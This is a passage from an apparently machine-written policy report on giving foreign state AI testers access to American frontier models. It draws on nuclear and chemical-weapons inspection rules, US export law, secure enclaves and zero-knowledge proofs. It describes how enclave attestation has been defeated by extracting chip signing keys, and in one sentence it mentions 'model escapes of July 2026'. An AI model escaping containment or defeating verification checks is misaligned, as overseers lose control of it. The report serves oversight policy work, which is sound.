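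The United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, accepted the protocol voluntarily. It can use a national security exclusion, quoted by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, to keep inspectors away from activities "with direct national security significance" and from related places and information, or it can admit them under managed access. A federal agency decides whether to use the exclusion, guided by the US government's own principles, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official American analysis of the protocol. Under *IAEA inspections and visits*, a section of the US Code, American government staff must accompany the inspectors at all times.

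The exclusion does little harm to nuclear inspection, because inspectors are not trying to find out whether the United States has nuclear weapons. The United States accepted the protocol partly to help the agency get better at detecting secret programmes in other countries. A similar clause for AI could rule out most of the inspection, because the US government treats the hacking ability of the strongest American models as a national security matter, and foreign testers want to measure that ability.

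The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles secrets in more detail. A member country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for a challenge inspection of a particular site. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host may:

- remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
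- ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

The host country may withhold things to protect national security, but not to hide a breach. When it does withhold something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from a doorway. Nobody from the accusing or the accused country may serve on the inspection team.

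The convention also sets deadlines. If the two sides cannot agree on the boundary of the site, they have 72 hours to negotiate there, while the inspectors monitor the vehicles that leave. After that, the host's proposed boundary applies, but it must include the whole area that the accusing country asked to inspect. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so it can't keep them out by prolonging the dispute.

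The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows inspectors' reports to contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons rewrite the information in a less sensitive form before it leaves the organisation. A special commission considers leaks that involve both a member country and the organisation.

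Inspectors use the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules in routine visits, but no country has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a hostile host would meet the deadlines. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) calls such a request uncharted territory.

### What American export law already allows

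The export regulations that the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to cut off foreign users also provide for inspectors. Section 740.11, known as Licence Exception GOV, lets exporters deal with governments and international bodies without a licence in certain cases. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of the regulations, shows the section, *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, as it stood on 8 June, four days before the Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic.

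The exception lets exporters send equipment and software to the IAEA for its inspections. For the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, it also covers technology that foreign inspectors learn about by looking at American equipment or talking to the people who run it, but it does not let them take samples out of the United States. The same approach would work well for model weights, which a tester could study but not remove.

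AISI qualifies under another paragraph, which covers agencies of "cooperating governments", though it is not an international inspectorate. These governments include Britain, whose science ministry runs AISI, and most other American allies, as well as Singapore and Taiwan. The EU's AI Office almost certainly does not qualify, because Cyprus, an EU member, is not on the list. The regulation gives the EU's aviation safety agency as an example of a body excluded because some of its members are not listed. A private auditor such as Apollo Research, in London, does not qualify either.

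Even for AISI, the paragraph excludes several groups of sensitive items. One is a category of cybersecurity items that includes some technology for breaking into computers, so the paragraph might not cover a model's most dangerous replies in a hacking test. A separate exception covers some exports of these items.

The exception would probably not have helped AISI in June. According to BIS's *License Exceptions*, these exceptions waive licence requirements that come from the department's control list, but the June requirement came from a letter. Ordinarily, a tester in London seems to need no licence to send prompts to a hosted model. The exception would matter more if the department put models on the control list.

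Another paragraph covers cooperative programmes between the US and foreign governments. The exporter needs a contract with a US agency and written authorisation from the responsible agency, specifying the items and recipients. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, could perhaps use this paragraph for joint testing with AISI. It would first have to show that the programme was "authorized by law", which may be difficult if the programme is based on an informal memorandum.

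Commerce could solve the problem more simply by exempting named state testers in any future letter, much as Lutnick exempted more than 100 organisations on 26 June.

### Designs for AI

Governments and developers could arrange access in several ways, and could combine them.

| Design | What the foreign tester learns | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's premises | Potentially anything, including internals and training data | Weights and documents never leave the building |
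| Testing on the home government's premises | How the model behaves, and perhaps its internals | The same, and officials can watch the whole test |
| Joint testing | How the model behaves, plus the home tester's view of it | Nothing is hidden, but the home government knows what the foreign tester found |
| Sharing results | Scores and conclusions | The model and any attack code |
| Mutual recognition | That a trusted body tested the model to an agreed standard | The model, and detailed results if necessary |
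| Fixed limit on home review | Whatever it would have learned anyway, after a known wait | The home government's head start |

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 show what testing on a developer's premises can involve. ITPro reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models while OpenAI is still training them. OpenAI said the work also met its commitments under a White House accord in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. So the US government accepts extensive outside access in principle, at least for private evaluators.

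On-site testing does not remove every risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers can accidentally carry know-how from one to another. One remedy is a clean team, which Brundage and colleagues define as people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. Another is a clean room, an isolated workspace from which information cannot easily be taken out.

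Having foreign inspectors work on the home government's premises can expose the inspectors' own secrets. Britain's AISI designs some of its tests with help from the intelligence services, and American officials who watched those tests would learn what Britain knows. AISI might then leave out its best tests.

In joint testing, which the US and Britain tried in 2024, the host country's staff accompany the foreign testers, as escorts accompany nuclear inspectors, but they also take part in the testing. The two countries' agreement also raised the possibility of exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. The tests relied on goodwill, because the American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

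The partnership has since become looser. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes the separate agreements Microsoft made with CAISI and AISI in May 2026, and the two institutes continue to work in parallel. They still publish together, but their joint assessment in July 2026 covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Neither government appears to have announced another joint pre-release test of a closed American model since 2024. Despite the 2024 agreement, the White House asked developers in September to make Britain wait, and ministers presented the October solution as a new achievement rather than a return to that agreement.

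Britain shares results with other allies. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for sharing information on the abilities and risks of advanced models, and the two countries will explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges. Britain's May agreement with Australia is similar. Neither announcement promises access to models. Canada and Australia may get no more than British summaries of tests, which AISI can share easily only if they leave out attack code and anything the developer gave AISI in confidence.

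Someone has to check that such a summary isn't misleading. The EU's code of practice provides no such check on the passages that developers black out for national security. A person cleared by the home government and trusted by the foreign authority could read the full text and confirm that the visible part is a fair account.

Mutual recognition goes further, because one country accepts another's test instead of running its own. American and EU drug regulators already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but nothing like this exists for AI. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from the international network of state testers. That is a start, but regulators abroad also need to see a tester's results and believe that it would publish bad news about a domestic company. CAISI has reportedly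 stopped publishing its assessments, which makes both harder.

A fixed time limit requires the least from the home government. It could be modeled on the chemical weapons rules, with a starting date and an outcome that takes effect if officials do nothing. The American system limits the government's own early access to 30 days but has no published date on which foreign testers may begin. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that when the White House finished its framework in August, it also didn't disclose when companies would start using it.

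### Proving facts about a model without showing it

Escorts and clean rooms protect a model by controlling people. Newer methods rely on special chips or mathematics.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything inside it, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which outsiders can check before sending it anything. A developer can load an encrypted model, a tester can load encrypted questions, and only the results come out.

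*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the enclave also ties the score to a fingerprint of the model. Customers can later check that they are talking to the model the auditor tested. This would help a state tester too, since a developer may change a model between testing and launch. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave, and each token cost almost 50 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cut that multiple to about five.

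In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues reported what they believe is the first test of this kind on a company's closed model with another organisation's secret questions. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. Singapore's state tester used private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran a separate test. Everything ran on one Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. A 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic had used GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and five sample questions.

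The new trial still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of the code was proprietary, so the testers could not inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Google, the company under test, also signed and verified the fingerprint through its own service. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that the largest models will need many linked chips.

Enclaves are also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. Security researchers have extracted the secret signing keys from current server chips with cheap equipment, then passed Nvidia's checks while running the work outside the enclave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore argues for asking which opponent a chip could resist instead of simply calling it "tamper-proof". A developer or home government that hosts the enclave has that physical access. The two sides could put the machine in a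 data centre that neither controls, or the tester could seal it, as the IAEA seals nuclear equipment.

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't depend on trusting hardware. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and training data and later prove a fact about them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which an auditor chooses a calculation, and the developer runs it on the hidden data and proves that it did so correctly. An auditor might use it to check whether the training data included a certain set of virology papers.

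These proofs are too slow for the strongest models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an established method took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's weights to the checker, which a developer might not accept. For proofs about training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, while the best open models now have trillions. It estimates the cost by measuring each operation separately on artificial data.

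State testers could soon use enclaves to put lists of questions to small or medium-sized models. They cannot yet use them for the hacking tests that most concern the US government, in which a model works for hours with tools on a simulated network. Trask and colleagues mention such tests only as a future possibility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 ways for countries to check each other's AI work without exposing secrets, and lists unsolved research problems. Scher and Thiergart's advice in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is more practical for now. They say physical inspection can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

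### A worked case: two weeks to patch

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on Monday 1 February and plans to give it to partners on Wednesday 3 March. AISI wants 20 working days to measure how well the model can hack. US agencies want until 15 February to use the model to find and repair holes in their own systems. If AISI waits for them, it gets 12 working days before the launch. The two governments could agree on these terms instead:

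- AISI starts on 1 February, with named testers who use the model on the developer's servers.
- Until 15 February, the testers' accounts connect the model only to simulated networks, with no internet access, and nobody uses it to search real software for unknown flaws.
- Until 15 February, only scores and written findings go to London, and attack code stays on the servers.
- If the model finds a flaw in real software anyway, AISI tells the software's maker and both governments within a day.
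- The restrictions end on 15 February unless the US names, in writing, a flaw that it still has to repair. It can extend them once, by five working days.

AISI gets its 20 days, and because it has measured earlier models on simulated networks, it can do most of this work in the first two weeks and turn to real software later. The US gets time to patch, during which AISI can't use the model to find American weaknesses. A thief who stole a tester's password would reach only the simulated network, as long as the developer had set up the accounts properly. The model escapes of July 2026 show that developers cannot take proper setup for granted.

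Some disagreements would remain. To run its tests on the developer's servers, AISI would have to put its simulated networks there, where the developer and perhaps American officials could study them. AISI could encrypt the records of its tests and release the key only after a suspected leak, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as grounds for suspicion.

Britain would also object that American agencies could spend two weeks using the new model to search their systems for flaws while British agencies could not. The US could offer to share the flaws it found, but intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. Britain might also want to pass AISI's findings to Canada and Australia, and the US might refuse.

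The extension clause would be the hardest to police. Only the US would know whether a flaw was still open, and it would be unlikely to let an outsider examine its systems. Allowing only one five-day extension would limit the delay for AISI, which could use the time to run more simulated tests. But nothing in the agreement would stop the Commerce Department from sending the developer another letter like the one it sent in June, without exempting AISI by name.
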